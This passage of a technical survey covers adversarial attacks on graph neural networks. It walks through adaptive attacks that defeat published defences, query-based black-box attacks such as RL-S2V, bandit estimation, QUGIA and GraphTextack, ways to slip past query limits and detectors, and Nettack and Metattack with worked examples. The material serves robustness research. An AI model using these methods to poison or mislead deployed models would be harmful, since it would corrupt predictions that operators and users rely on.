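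Geisler and colleagues also found that many attacks on overall accuracy were maximising the wrong quantity. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so attackers maximise a smoother loss instead, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the victim's probability for the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score (the number that goes into the softmax) has size 1 − p. This is 0.95 for a node that the victim already misclassifies with p = 0.05, but only 0.45 for one that it barely gets right with p = 0.55. The attack therefore wastes flips on nodes that are already misclassified. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw the cross-entropy rise while accuracy stayed the same.

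The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, has a different fault. It is based on the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. It excludes nodes that the victim already gets wrong, but it rewards shrinking the margin equally for every correctly classified node. In the worst case, an attack uses its whole budget on confident predictions and changes none of them.

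Geisler and colleagues wanted a loss that concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary. They first tried cross-entropy restricted to the nodes that the victim still classifies correctly, which made a greedy attack more than 200% stronger but hardly helped PGD. They suggest that a node drops out of the loss as soon as it flips, the next projection then shrinks the values of the edges that flipped it, and the node returns to its correct class. Their preferred loss is the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, tanh(highest wrong score − correct score). Its slope is 1 at the boundary and falls to 0.07 when the scores are 2 apart, in either direction. A node therefore still contributes to the gradient just after it flips, and contributes less as its margin grows. The better losses could double the strength of an attack with the same access to the victim and the same budget.

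### Does surviving a transferred attack make a model robust?

Researchers have proposed many GNNs with built-in defences. They used to test nearly all of them with a transfer attack designed on an ordinary GCN, and reported that the defended model's accuracy held up. Such an attack doesn't take the defence into account, whereas an adaptive attack is designed against the specific victim, including its defence.

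Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and built adaptive attacks on seven. They chose the seven before running any experiments, taking one or two from each of their main categories, usually the most cited. They left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to simulate many attacks within each training run.

| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
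|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Considers only edges that survive the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces A with a simplified, low-rank version | Favours edges that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Trains several copies with different random seeds, without the costliest part of the training loss |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features and spreads them over several steps | Fixes the randomness and starts from an attack on ProGNN |
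| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer | Lets gradients through to edges that the filter removes |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and plays down uncertain features | Uses the gradients directly, with a small numerical correction for poisoning |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the weighted average over neighbours with an approximate median | Computes distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge has a gradient |

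Several of these defences made the gradients useless without making the model safe. A hard filter, for example, gives a gradient of zero for every edge it removes, and division by tiny numbers can make the gradient explode. Attackers got around this by replacing or removing the component responsible in their own copy of the victim. They computed gradients on the modified copy and tested the resulting graph on the unmodified defence.

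SVD-GCN shows how this works. Its low-rank approximation keeps the main patterns in the adjacency matrix and discards the detail. Nettack's false edges mostly fall into the detail, so the defence removes them. The gradients of the approximation itself are very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that the main patterns depend heavily on a few nodes, and that edges at those nodes pass through the approximation almost intact. They therefore left the approximation of the clean graph fixed and multiplied each proposed change by a weight that estimates how much of it would survive:

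LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W

LRA stands for the low-rank approximation, δA for the attacker's changes and W for the weights. The right-hand side has well-behaved gradients. The resulting attack mostly adds links to high-degree nodes. A first working version took three days to develop, and the attack on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

On Cora-ML, adaptive attacks cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in another, where random guessing among the seven classes would score 14%. The other defences lost less, but all seven defences were less robust than originally reported. Almost half did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the rest did about the same. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, but these gains depended on the dataset. GRAND, for example, did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

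Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adaptive attacks lower robustness by 40% on average. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of a model's accuracy against the attacker's budget, so this isn't a fall of 40 percentage points in accuracy. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that ignores the edges, because a defender whose GNN does worse than that should discard the graph. The fall in robustness was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

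The comparison was fair to the defences in that the team retuned the defences' settings to make them as robust as possible at the same clean accuracy. But it probably overstates how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. For attacks on single nodes, the transferred attack was always Nettack, while the adaptive result was the best of several methods, including Greedy Brute Force, so some of the gap may come from a better search. Either way, the published robustness figures were too high.

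Mujkanovic and colleagues also tried each adaptive attack on the other models. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack built for a model hurt that model more than any other attack did. They released the altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences, but warned that passing it is not enough to show that a defence is robust. They note that SVD-GCN would partly pass if it were new and the collection lacked the graphs made to attack it.

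### Evaluations since then

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) responded to this criticism with adaptive evasion attacks on single nodes of Cora-ML and Citeseer. It tested several of the defences above and two other models, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN. Only those two and the soft-median defence clearly outperformed an ordinary GCN, and at larger attack budgets all three did worse than an MLP.

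According to them, the three models share a principle. An ordinary GCN in effect pulls a node towards each neighbour with a force that grows with the difference between them, so one very unusual neighbour can do a lot of harm. In the three better models, the force is roughly the same however large the difference is. This limits the harm from any single false edge, but ten false edges still pull ten times as hard as one. Hou and colleagues therefore designed a model, RUNG, in which the force shrinks as the difference grows and is zero beyond a threshold. They report that RUNG is much more robust and no less accurate on clean data. An attacker who knows the threshold could presumably look for false neighbours whose difference from the node is just below it.

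Newer work has not always used adaptive attacks. *GPromptShield* (2026) proposes a defence for graph prompt tuning, which adapts a pretrained GNN to a new task by learning a small addition to its input. The paper uses Mujkanovic and colleagues' collection of about 2,700 altered graphs, with budgets of up to 15%, and describes it as a minimal standard for adaptive robustness. Those graphs predate the defence, so none of them targets its particular weaknesses.

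*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, appears to contradict the 2023 results, but most of its more than 453,000 experiments used attacks designed on a fixed surrogate. It measured the share of target nodes, all correctly classified beforehand, that the victim got wrong after the attack. With one changed edge per target, GNNGuard had the lowest rates of any defence on three citation networks, at 5.0% for evasion and 5.9% for poisoning, even though it is one of the seven defences that lost much of their reported robustness under adaptive attack.

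The two results are compatible because they address different questions. Ngo and colleagues assume that neither attacker nor defender knows the other's model or strategy, and they explicitly exclude attacks built to get around a particular defence. Their figures also suggest that the fixed attacks were poorly suited to GNNGuard. On Cora, the six designed evasion attacks misled an ordinary GCN on 26% to 32% of targets but GNNGuard on 7% to 8%. A simple baseline that uses no gradients misled GNNGuard on 6%.

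They report only marginal differences between PR-BCD run on a surrogate and PR-BCD run directly on the defended victim, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. A possible reason is that running a standard gradient attack on a defence is not enough. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rework GNNGuard's filter and one of its numerical constants before they could get useful gradients from it, and an attack without such changes may not truly adapt to the defence.

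In the benchmark, GNNGuard had an error rate of zero under every attack on Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. That score means very little, because GNNGuard had deleted all the edges, so changing them had no effect.

### What a white-box test can establish

A white-box test is useful because it estimates the worst case, even though few real attackers have white-box access. If a model withstands an attacker who knows everything, it will probably withstand one who knows less. A model that has withstood only transferred attacks may be safe only because nobody has yet studied its defence, a step that took half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

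Testing a model with attacks can overestimate its robustness but cannot underestimate it. A model's worst-case accuracy is the lowest it can reach on any graph within the budget, so its accuracy on any such graph that an attacker finds is an upper limit on the worst case. A failed attack shows only that this search, with this loss and these settings, found nothing. The papers that introduced SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC both tested their defences with their own adaptive attacks, but later attacks did more damage.

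An exhaustive search finds the exact worst case for a given model and budget, but it is feasible only for very small budgets. Dai and colleagues, for example, could try every permitted single-edge deletion. With 253 flips among 3.1 million pairs, there are too many combinations to check. The alternative is a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction. Certificates set a lower limit on robustness and attacks set an upper limit, so the true value lies between the two.

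Both kinds of result apply only to the attack budget tested. Xu and colleagues trained a GCN to resist attacks on 5% of Cora's edges. Under a PGD attack of that size, its error was 22.0%, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary GCN. When the attacker could change 10% of the edges, the errors were 32.1% and 32.7%, respectively.

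## How much can an attacker do with the victim's outputs alone?

With enough queries, an attacker who sees only the victim's outputs can do as much damage as one who has its gradients. Greedy Brute Force does this for single nodes, but it needs roughly 12,000 queries to choose one edge flip in Cora-ML, which few real services would allow. Researchers therefore look for query attacks that do similar damage with tens or hundreds of queries.

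### What a failed attempt reveals

Most small changes to a graph don't change the label the victim predicts. When Dai and colleagues deleted one random edge near each target in Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 78.5%, so it kept roughly 97% of its correct predictions. An attacker who deletes edges at random and sees only labels therefore gets the same answer almost every time. With scores, the attacker can also tell which failed deletions helped. If three separate deletions lower the correct class's probability from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.60 and 0.85, the attacker can build on the second.

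The genetic algorithm in the same paper depends on this. It ranks its candidate graphs by the victim's loss and keeps the best. It then combines edge changes from pairs of the graphs it kept, and sometimes moves one end of a changed edge to another node. With labels alone, nearly all the candidates would tie, so the algorithm would have little basis for ranking them.

Scores matter less when the budget is so small that the attacker can try every allowed change. If every paper had four links and none of a target's neighbours were linked to each other, there would be 16 edges within two steps of the target. The attacker could test every single-edge deletion with 16 queries, and would need only the label to recognise a success. This probably helps to explain why the gradient, score and label attacks on Cora, which could each delete only one such edge, ended within 0.1 percentage points of each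 other. A second deletion would raise the number of combinations to 120, and letting the attacker add links to any of Cora's 2,708 papers would raise it much further.

### Learning which edges to change

RL-S2V, the label-only attack by Dai and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to high rewards. The program adds or deletes one edge at a time, choosing each change based on the target and the graph as altered so far. It receives a reward only after m changes, where m is the budget, when the victim classifies the altered graph.

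The program learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the final reward if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. It then takes the action with the highest value. A graph with n nodes has about n²/2 pairs, so on Cora the program would have to rate 3.7 million possible edges at every step. RL-S2V avoids this by choosing the two ends of the edge separately. One function, Q¹, rates each node u as the first end, and another, Q², rates each node v as the second end once u is fixed:

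Q¹(s, u) = maxᵥ Q²(s, u, v)

The value of a first node is the value of the best edge that starts there. If Q¹ and Q² are both accurate, picking the best u and then the best v gives the same edge as comparing all the pairs. On Cora this takes about 5,400 ratings per step, and the work grows with n instead of n². This reduces the attacker's own computation, because both functions run on the attacker's machine, but it doesn't directly reduce the number of queries to the victim.

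If the victim returns only labels, the reward is 1 when its final answer is wrong and −1 when it is right. If the victim returns scores, the attacker can use the victim's loss as the reward instead. The three deletions above all earn a label reward of −1, but their losses are 0.13, 0.51 and 0.16, so with the loss as the reward, the second deletion earns the most. The published results for RL-S2V use the label reward.

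RL-S2V handles such uninformative rewards by pooling them to learn a single pair of functions for all targets. Both functions are structure2vec GNNs, which rate a node by its surroundings, so a success at one target also raises the ratings of similar nodes around other targets.

The table gives the accuracy of a victim that counts the connected components of synthetic graphs, using five rounds of message passing.

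| Attack | What it uses | 15–20 nodes | 40–50 nodes | 90–100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random changes | Nothing | 97.7% | 85.7% | 82.8% |
| GradArgmax | Gradients | 97.7% | 75.5% | 68.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | Scores | 85.9% | 42.5% | 61.1% |
| RL-S2V | Labels | 91.3% | 49.5% | 64.7% |

Dai and colleagues tested 12 combinations of graph size and number of rounds. In all 12, RL-S2V did more damage than the white-box GradArgmax, and the genetic algorithm did more than RL-S2V, by 0.6 to 7.0 percentage points. That range is only a rough estimate of how much access to the victim's scores helps an attacker, because the genetic algorithm starts a new search for every graph, while RL-S2V applies one learned policy to all of them. RL-S2V may also have found the victim's weaknesses more easily because both use the structure2vec architecture.

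Some of the changes RL-S2V found are simple. In one example, it added an edge between two nodes that were four steps apart in the same component. Such an edge cannot change the number of components, but a victim with four rounds of message passing then predicted one component instead of two.

On the citation networks, where the victim was a GCN, RL-S2V lowered accuracy more than random deletion did. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.7% on Citeseer, compared with 67.6% under random deletion, and from 79.9% to 72.8% on Pubmed, compared with 79.0% under random deletion.

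Once trained, RL-S2V can attack new targets without any queries. On 150 new graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, it lowered the component counter's accuracy from 98.7% to 44.7%, about as much as on the graphs it was trained on. The attack lost more of its effectiveness on new targets in citation networks. On Pubmed, for example, it lowered accuracy on these targets by about two-thirds as much as an exhaustive search did. Dai and colleagues conclude from the synthetic graphs that the victim's mistakes are consistent enough for an attacker to learn them. The paper doesn't report how many queries the training used, so it is unclear how many targets an attacker would need to attack before the training saved queries overall.

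### Estimating a gradient from scores

Scores also let an attacker estimate the gradient and then use it as a white-box attacker would. The obvious way is to raise and lower one input slightly, compare the two scores, and repeat this for every input. ZOO, an attack originally built for image classifiers, works this way. To attack one node in a graph of N nodes, it needs 2N queries per step, because the node could gain or lose a link to any of the others. On Cora, that is 5,416 queries per step.

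Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, reduced this to one query per step. Their attacker controls the target node, knows its neighbours and may flip its links. As in PGD, the attack gives each possible flip a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers form a vector v. In each round, the attacker:

1. draws a random direction u of length 1 and moves v a small distance δ along it;
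2. flips the B links with the largest values, where B is the edge budget, and queries the victim with the resulting graph;
3. computes the loss L, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong one, so that a lower value is better for the attacker;
4. estimates the gradient as (N/δ) · L · u, takes a step against it and projects the result back into the budget.

A single estimate of this kind is nearly useless, but the average over many random directions is close to the true gradient. Suppose only one flip is possible, δ is 0.1, and the loss is 0.50 just above the current value and 0.40 just below it. The upward estimate is 10 × 0.50 = 5.0 and the downward estimate is −10 × 0.40 = −4.0. Both are far from the true slope of 0.5, but their average equals it.

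The method's name comes from the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an option and learns only that option's reward. Success is measured by regret, which here is the total loss over T queries minus the total loss from the best fixed set of flips. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times √N · T^(3/4). The average regret per query is therefore at most a constant times √N / T^(1/4), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

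This guarantee is weak for attacks of realistic length. For Cora, √N is about 52, so after 50 queries the bound on the average gap is about 20 times the constant. It falls to the constant itself only when T reaches N², or about 7.3 million queries. If the scores are probabilities, the loss can't vary by more than 2 anyway. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, so that a search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best, though the paper acknowledges that the loss often isn't convex. It also assumes that the fractional values are rounded at random, but the algorithm takes the B largest.

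The experiments are therefore the main evidence for the attack. Its success rate is the share of 100 correctly classified targets that the victim misclassifies after the attack. With 50 queries and up to five flips per target, the rate exceeded 80% on three citation networks against both a GCN and SGC, a simplified GCN without ReLU. RL-S2V, retrained with a score-based reward, reached at most 80%. Against a graph classifier working on images converted to graphs, with 15 flips allowed, the attack succeeded on about 60% of targets and RL-S2V on less than 53%. RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to reach the same success rate.

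Five flips is a large budget, however, because the average paper has about four links in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer. The attacker can change more links than an average paper had originally, so a changed prediction may not be an error.

The published settings also raise doubts about how much the gradient estimate contributes. With a step size of 10⁻⁴ and δ at 10⁻⁶, a loss of 0.5 on Cora would move a typical entry of v by about 2,600, but entries must lie between 0 and 1. The projection would then erase almost all the information from earlier rounds. If the code follows the published algorithm, the search may be closer to trying 50 random sets of links than to gradient descent. That result would still be useful, because it would mean that a node with few links is easy to mislead by trial and error.

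### Finding the decision boundary with labels

An attacker who sees only the victim's labels can use them to measure the distance to a decision boundary, where the label changes, even though labels give no loss from which to estimate a gradient. *A Hard Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack on graph classifiers that searches for the nearest such boundary. Wang and colleagues describe the attack as based on ZOO.

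A search of this kind can start from any ordering of the possible flips. The attacker applies the first flip, then the first two, and so on, until the label changes. The number of flips needed is the distance to the boundary in that direction. A graph with 20 nodes has 190 pairs of nodes, so each ordering gives at most 190 altered graphs. If the label changes only once along the ordering, the attacker can find that point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about eight queries.

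The attacker can then change the ordering slightly and check whether the distance shrinks. A single query can show an improvement, because the new ordering is better if the victim gives the wrong label at a shorter distance than the current best. The attacker thus recovers some of the information that scores would have given directly. The distance is still coarse, because it is counted in whole flips and many orderings give the same number, and a large graph has far more pairs to order.

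A boundary search looks for the smallest change that causes a given error, whereas the other attacks here maximise the error within a fixed budget. An attacker who mostly wants to avoid attention may prefer a boundary search, even if it takes more queries.

### Adding nodes instead of changing edges

Two recent attacks inject new nodes and use no surrogate, because a surrogate with a different architecture from the victim's is thought to mislead the attacker. One of them, QUGIA, from *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is an evasion attack on inductive models, designed to lower accuracy on all the test nodes.

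QUGIA starts with the test nodes that have the most neighbours in the test set. It links a new node to one of these test nodes and to some of its neighbours, and gives the new node a copy of the test node's features. It then changes a fixed number of the copied features to the opposite extreme of their range, queries the victim, and keeps the new combination if the victim's margin on the group shrinks. It records which features have helped and uses this to choose which to change next. It adds any leftover links to the nodes closest to the decision boundary.

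The victims were three ordinary models (GCN, GAT and APPNP) and three with defences that use the similarity of neighbours, including GNNGuard. The attacker could add new nodes equal to 1% to 5% of those already in the graph, each with no more links than the average node. The table shows results at 5%. Liu and colleagues call the figures accuracy, but many are close to 1, so they are probably fractions of the model's accuracy without an attack. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

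| Victims | Dataset | Best surrogate attack | G2A2C | QUGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cora | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.815 |
| Ordinary | Pubmed | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.820 |
| Ordinary | arXiv | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.778 |
| Defended | Cora | 0.908 | 0.982 | 0.818 |
| Defended | Pubmed | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.833 |
| Defended | arXiv | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.765 |

The surrogates had the same architecture as the victim, which favours surrogate attacks, but QUGIA still did clearly better. Queries can't be the whole reason, because G2A2C, an older query attack based on reinforcement learning, had the same maximum number of queries per injected node as QUGIA and was the weakest of the three in every row. Liu and colleagues attribute this to G2A2C's focus on one node at a time, while QUGIA tries to mislead a whole neighbourhood with each new node.

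QUGIA does about equally well against both groups of victims, probably because it copies features. A defence that cuts links between dissimilar nodes is unlikely to cut a link between a node and its near-duplicate. Surrogate attacks can add a term that keeps neighbours similar, but in these tests the term made the attacks weaker against ordinary models.

The other attack, GraphTextack (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026), is a poisoning attack on GNNs that get their node features from a language model. The poisoned model doesn't exist until the attack is over, so the attacker queries the current model and relies on the retrained model to react in a similar way.

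GraphTextack keeps a population of candidate nodes, each defined by its links and by a class from which it samples its features. It rates each candidate s by

fitness(s) = α · Δ(s) + β · PR(s)

where Δ is the average change in the victim's confidence for the nodes within two steps of the new one, and PR is the new node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is. The best candidates survive, exchange links and classes, and mutate at random. After a set number of generations, the attack injects the winner and starts again for the next node.

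One of the two victims was One-for-All, which encodes the text of many kinds of graph in the same way. Adding 5% more nodes lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 62.0% on Cora and from 71.7% to 42.1% on PubMed. However, a heuristic that attaches new nodes mainly to well-connected ones lowered PubMed accuracy to 51.0% without querying the victim, which is about 70% of the drop the attack caused there.

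An ablation on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, gives a more direct estimate of what the queries add. The full attack lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 61.4%. Without Δ, the part of the fitness that depends on the victim's answers, accuracy fell only to 66.8%. The queries therefore account for a little over a third of the drop. Without PageRank, accuracy fell to 62.0%, almost as low as with the full attack.

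GraphTextack's lead over surrogate attacks is also much smaller than QUGIA's. At the 5% budget, it was the strongest attack on four of five datasets, but its lead was only 0.06 to 1.05 percentage points, and its results on those four varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points between runs. On the fifth, WikiCS, a surrogate attack called WTGIA did slightly better. GraphTextack's lead may be smaller because it is a poisoning attack. Retraining changes the victim's parameters, so some of what the attacker learned from queries no longer applies.

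### The same model with and without gradients

Most of these comparisons change the attack method along with the access. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, come closer to isolating the effect of access. They attacked ZeroG, a model pretrained to work on graphs from different fields, once with gradients and once with scores alone. ZeroG turns each node's text into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of the class descriptions. Both attacks changed the node's embedding directly, within the same budget. Success here means the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes.

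| Budget (fraction) | White-box success | Score-based success | Score-based as share of white-box | Mean queries per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.148 | 73% | 343 |
| 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.307 | 80% | 305 |
| 0.4 | 0.645 | 0.534 | 83% | 237 |

With a few hundred queries per node, the attacker achieved roughly three-quarters or more of the white-box result. It needs fewer queries as the budget grows, presumably because the search stops once the label changes, which happens sooner with a larger budget.

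A real user of ZeroG could not carry out this attack. Users submit text and the model computes the embedding, so the attacker would need a text that produces the altered embedding, and there may be none. The paper's word-editing attack uses gradients to choose the words. The table shows how well scores replace gradients when the attacker can make arbitrarily small changes. Edges and words can only be changed in discrete steps, which makes the search harder for both the attacker with gradients and the one with only scores. Gradients are also less reliable for such changes, so the gap between the two attackers could be smaller or larger than in the table.

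### Query limits, detection and cost

| Attack | Output used | What it changes | Reported queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (2018) | Scores | Edges | About 1,000 per target |
| RL-S2V | Labels | Edges | No count for training; none for new targets |
| Bandit attack | Scores | Up to 5 links per node | 50 per target |
| Search on ZeroG | Scores | Node embedding | 237 to 343 per node |
| QUGIA | Scores | 1% to 5% extra nodes | Capped, but the main text gives no figure |
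| GraphTextack | Scores | 1% to 5% extra nodes | No figure in the main text |

Attacks on overall accuracy can use far more queries than attacks on one node. If GraphTextack used the 100 candidates and 10 rounds of the 2018 genetic algorithm, it would evaluate 1,000 graphs for each injected node. Injecting 135 nodes, five per cent of the number in Cora, would therefore take 135,000 evaluations. Ma and colleagues describe the queries as lightweight and report that GraphTextack had the shortest average running time of the attacks they compared. But running time matters most to an attacker who has the victim model on their own machine. An attacker who uses a remote service has to pay or wait for each query.

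Each GraphTextack query must also return the victim's confidence for every node within two steps of the new node, and most of those nodes belong to other people. QUGIA likewise needs scores for a whole neighbourhood. A service that returns scores only for the caller's own account would block both attacks as published, however many queries it allowed. The bandit attack needs scores for only one node, which the attacker controls.

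An operator could also return labels without scores, which would stop the bandit attack, QUGIA and GraphTextack as published. It would be a weak defence against other methods, given that RL-S2V, using labels alone, came within 0.6 to 7.0 points of the score-based attack on synthetic graphs. Limiting queries would slow an attacker who searches anew for each target. It would do less against a learned policy like RL-S2V's, because the attacker can collect the training answers slowly, or through several accounts, and then attack new targets without querying.

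Query attacks should be easy to notice, since they send many graphs that differ by only a few edges or features. An operator who stores recent queries could look for these near-duplicates. The experiments above don't show how well this would work, because the victim in them answers every query. Honest users also send similar graphs, for example when a chemist tries variants of one molecule, so a strict filter would produce false alarms.

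Checking each input by itself is another option, but its reliability depends on the model. Kumar and Mishra tested a detector that learns what clean representations look like and flags unusual ones. It worked almost perfectly on two models, but on ZeroG it caught only 8% of the attacked inputs at a setting that also flagged 5% of clean ones, barely better than flagging at random.

An attacker limited to a few queries can instead use them to label training data for a surrogate model, then search for damaging changes on the surrogate, where the victim's operator can't see it.

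## How does an attack built on a surrogate model work?

A surrogate only has to identify changes that also harm the victim's predictions, so it need not match the victim's accuracy or architecture. A very simple model can do this if both models mix information along the same edges. Nettack, the gray-box attack from 2018, uses such a model.

### Nettack's surrogate and search

Zügner and colleagues took a two-layer GCN and removed the ReLU between its layers. The two weight matrices then multiply into a single matrix W, and the surrogate becomes

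Z = softmax(Â²XW)

The attacker trains W on the clean graph with the known labels, then keeps it fixed. XW contains each node's class scores before any mixing along edges, so changing an edge changes Â² but not XW. The target's row of Â² contains the weight that each node within two steps has in the target's final scores.

The attack tries to maximise the loss

L = max over c ≠ y of [Â²XW]ₜ,c − [Â²XW]ₜ,y

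where t is the target and y its correct class. This is the highest wrong score minus the correct one, or the target's margin with the sign reversed. The softmax drops out because it doesn't affect differences between log-probabilities. Once L is above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

The search is greedy:

1. List every edge flip and feature flip that the limits allow.
2. Compute the loss that each flip would produce.
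3. Make the flip with the highest loss.
4. Repeat on the altered graph until the budget runs out.

The second step is exact, and it is cheap because each entry of Â² has a simple form:

[Â²]ᵤᵥ = (1/√(dᵤdᵥ)) · Σₖ 1/dₖ

The sum runs over the nodes k that have links to both u and v, counting self-loops. Flipping one edge changes two degrees and a few terms of the sum, so the attacker can update an entry without multiplying the matrices again. In Cora-ML, a direct attack has 2,809 possible edges to score at each step, and the attacker can score them all without a query or a new training run. Feature changes are even easier to score, because the loss is linear in X as long as the strongest wrong class stays the same, and the gradient then gives the exact effect of flipping an entry.

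Nettack also rejects flips that fail its tests of the degree distribution and of which features occur together. The degree test fits a power law to the degrees before and after the change. Nettack requires a p-value above 0.95, whereas statisticians usually conclude that two distributions differ only when the p-value is below 0.05. Two samples from the same distribution would fail Nettack's test 95% of the time. But because the test covers the degrees of the whole graph, it may not detect that one paper's degree has doubled.

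Nettack may remove any word from a paper's features, but it may add a word only if that word commonly appears alongside words the paper already has. Without this limit, the attack on Cora-ML added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. With it, the attack added words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" to the neural-network papers. Zügner and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded under both limits. When it could alter both edges and features, it needed only about three changes to make the surrogate misclassify a typical target.

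In tests on retrained models, the number of flips allowed was the target's degree plus two. After the attack, only 0.3% of targets with one to five links were still classified correctly, as were 5% of those with more than 100. This limit is generous because it lets the attacker replace a small neighbourhood completely. Still, the result shows that an attacker can use a surrogate without ReLU to find changes that work on a GCN with ReLU.

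The exact search takes a lot of computation when the attacker has many targets or a large graph. Jin and colleagues note that Nettack is too slow to use on large graphs.

### A four-node example

Suppose a graph has four nodes, two classes and two edges, 1–2 and 3–4. Node 1 is the target. Before mixing, each node's margin is its score in XW for node 1's correct class minus its score for the other class. The margins for nodes 1 to 4 are 0, +1, −1 and −1, so the target's own features favour neither class.

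Each node has degree 2, counting its self-loop. Nodes 1 and 2 therefore both have weight 0.5 in the target's result, and the target's margin after mixing is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The surrogate classifies it correctly. Nettack then scores the possible flips:

| Flip | Target's margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Delete 3–4 | 0.5 |
| Add 2–3 or 2–4 | 0.204 |
| Delete 1–2 | 0 |
| Add 1–3 or 1–4 | −0.018 |

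Adding the edge 1–3 raises the degrees of nodes 1 and 3 to 3. By the formula for Â², node 2's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.340, and nodes 3 and 4 enter with weights of 0.222 and 0.136. The margin is now 0.340 − 0.222 − 0.136, or about −0.018, so this one edge flips the prediction. Node 4 accounts for more than a third of the weight towards the wrong class, although the attacker never linked it to the target. The best influencer attack, which adds an edge at node 2, lowers the margin but doesn't flip the prediction.

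Now suppose the victim takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours in both layers, and has learned the same margins before mixing. Its clean margin for the target is also 0.5. After the attacker adds 1–3, nodes 2, 3 and 4 have weights 0.278, 0.222 and 0.111, and the margin falls to about −0.056, so the attack transfers even though the attacker used the wrong normalisation. Under both rules, the new edge reduces the helpful neighbour's weight and brings in two harmful nodes.

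The attack may fail if the victim model has a defence. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. If nodes 1 and 3 share few words, and the original neighbours share many, the defence deletes only the new edge, so the target's margin returns to 0.5 and the attack fails.

This outcome depends on the nodes' features as well as the margins, because the defence compares features, and two papers from different classes may still use many of the same words. If node 4 resembles node 1 more closely than node 3 does, the edge 1–4 might survive the filter and flip the prediction, just as 1–3 does on an undefended victim. Nettack's surrogate has no filter and gives the two edges the same score, so the search could easily pick the one that fails against the defence.

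A margin of −0.018 is also so thin that a small difference between the surrogate and the victim could reverse it. Nettack keeps making changes after the surrogate's prediction flips, until it has used its whole budget. Given a second change in this example, it would delete edge 1–2, which lowers the margin to about −0.51. Using the whole budget probably makes an attack more likely to transfer.

### Metattack and the effect of retraining

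Nettack computes its changes with weights trained on the clean graph. If the victim model trains after the attack, its weights will be different. For a few flips around one node, the difference seems small enough to ignore. But an attack meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph changes hundreds of edges, and then the effect on training matters most.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, designed Metattack for this purpose. They wrote poisoning as a problem with two levels:

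maximise L_atk(θ*, Ĝ) over Ĝ, where θ* minimises L_train(θ, Ĝ)

The inner level of the optimization problem is the victim's training, and the outer level is the attacker's search for a graph on which the trained weights still give a high error L_atk. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, so Metattack solves the problem for a surrogate, the same linear GCN that Nettack uses.

Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training process, much like a learning rate, and asks how the error after training would change if an entry of A changed slightly. The answer is the meta-gradient. To compute it, the attacker follows the training run step by step. Each training step updates the weights by

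θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇_θ L_train(θₜ, A)

where α is the step size. The new weights depend on A in two ways, through the old weights and through the training loss. Differentiating both gives

∇_A θₜ₊₁ = ∇_A θₜ − α ∇_A ∇_θ L_train(θₜ, A)

The attacker repeats this for every step (100 in the experiments). The meta-gradient then combines the direct effect of an edge on the final predictions with its effect through the final weights.

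A model with one weight shows why the second part matters. Suppose its output is aθ, where a is the strength of an edge, and the target output is 1. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on the loss (1 − aθ)²/2, which gives θ = 0.5a and an output of 0.5a². At a = 1, an attacker who uses an ordinary gradient holds θ fixed and gets a derivative of 0.5. The true derivative is 1, because strengthening the edge also increases the trained weight.

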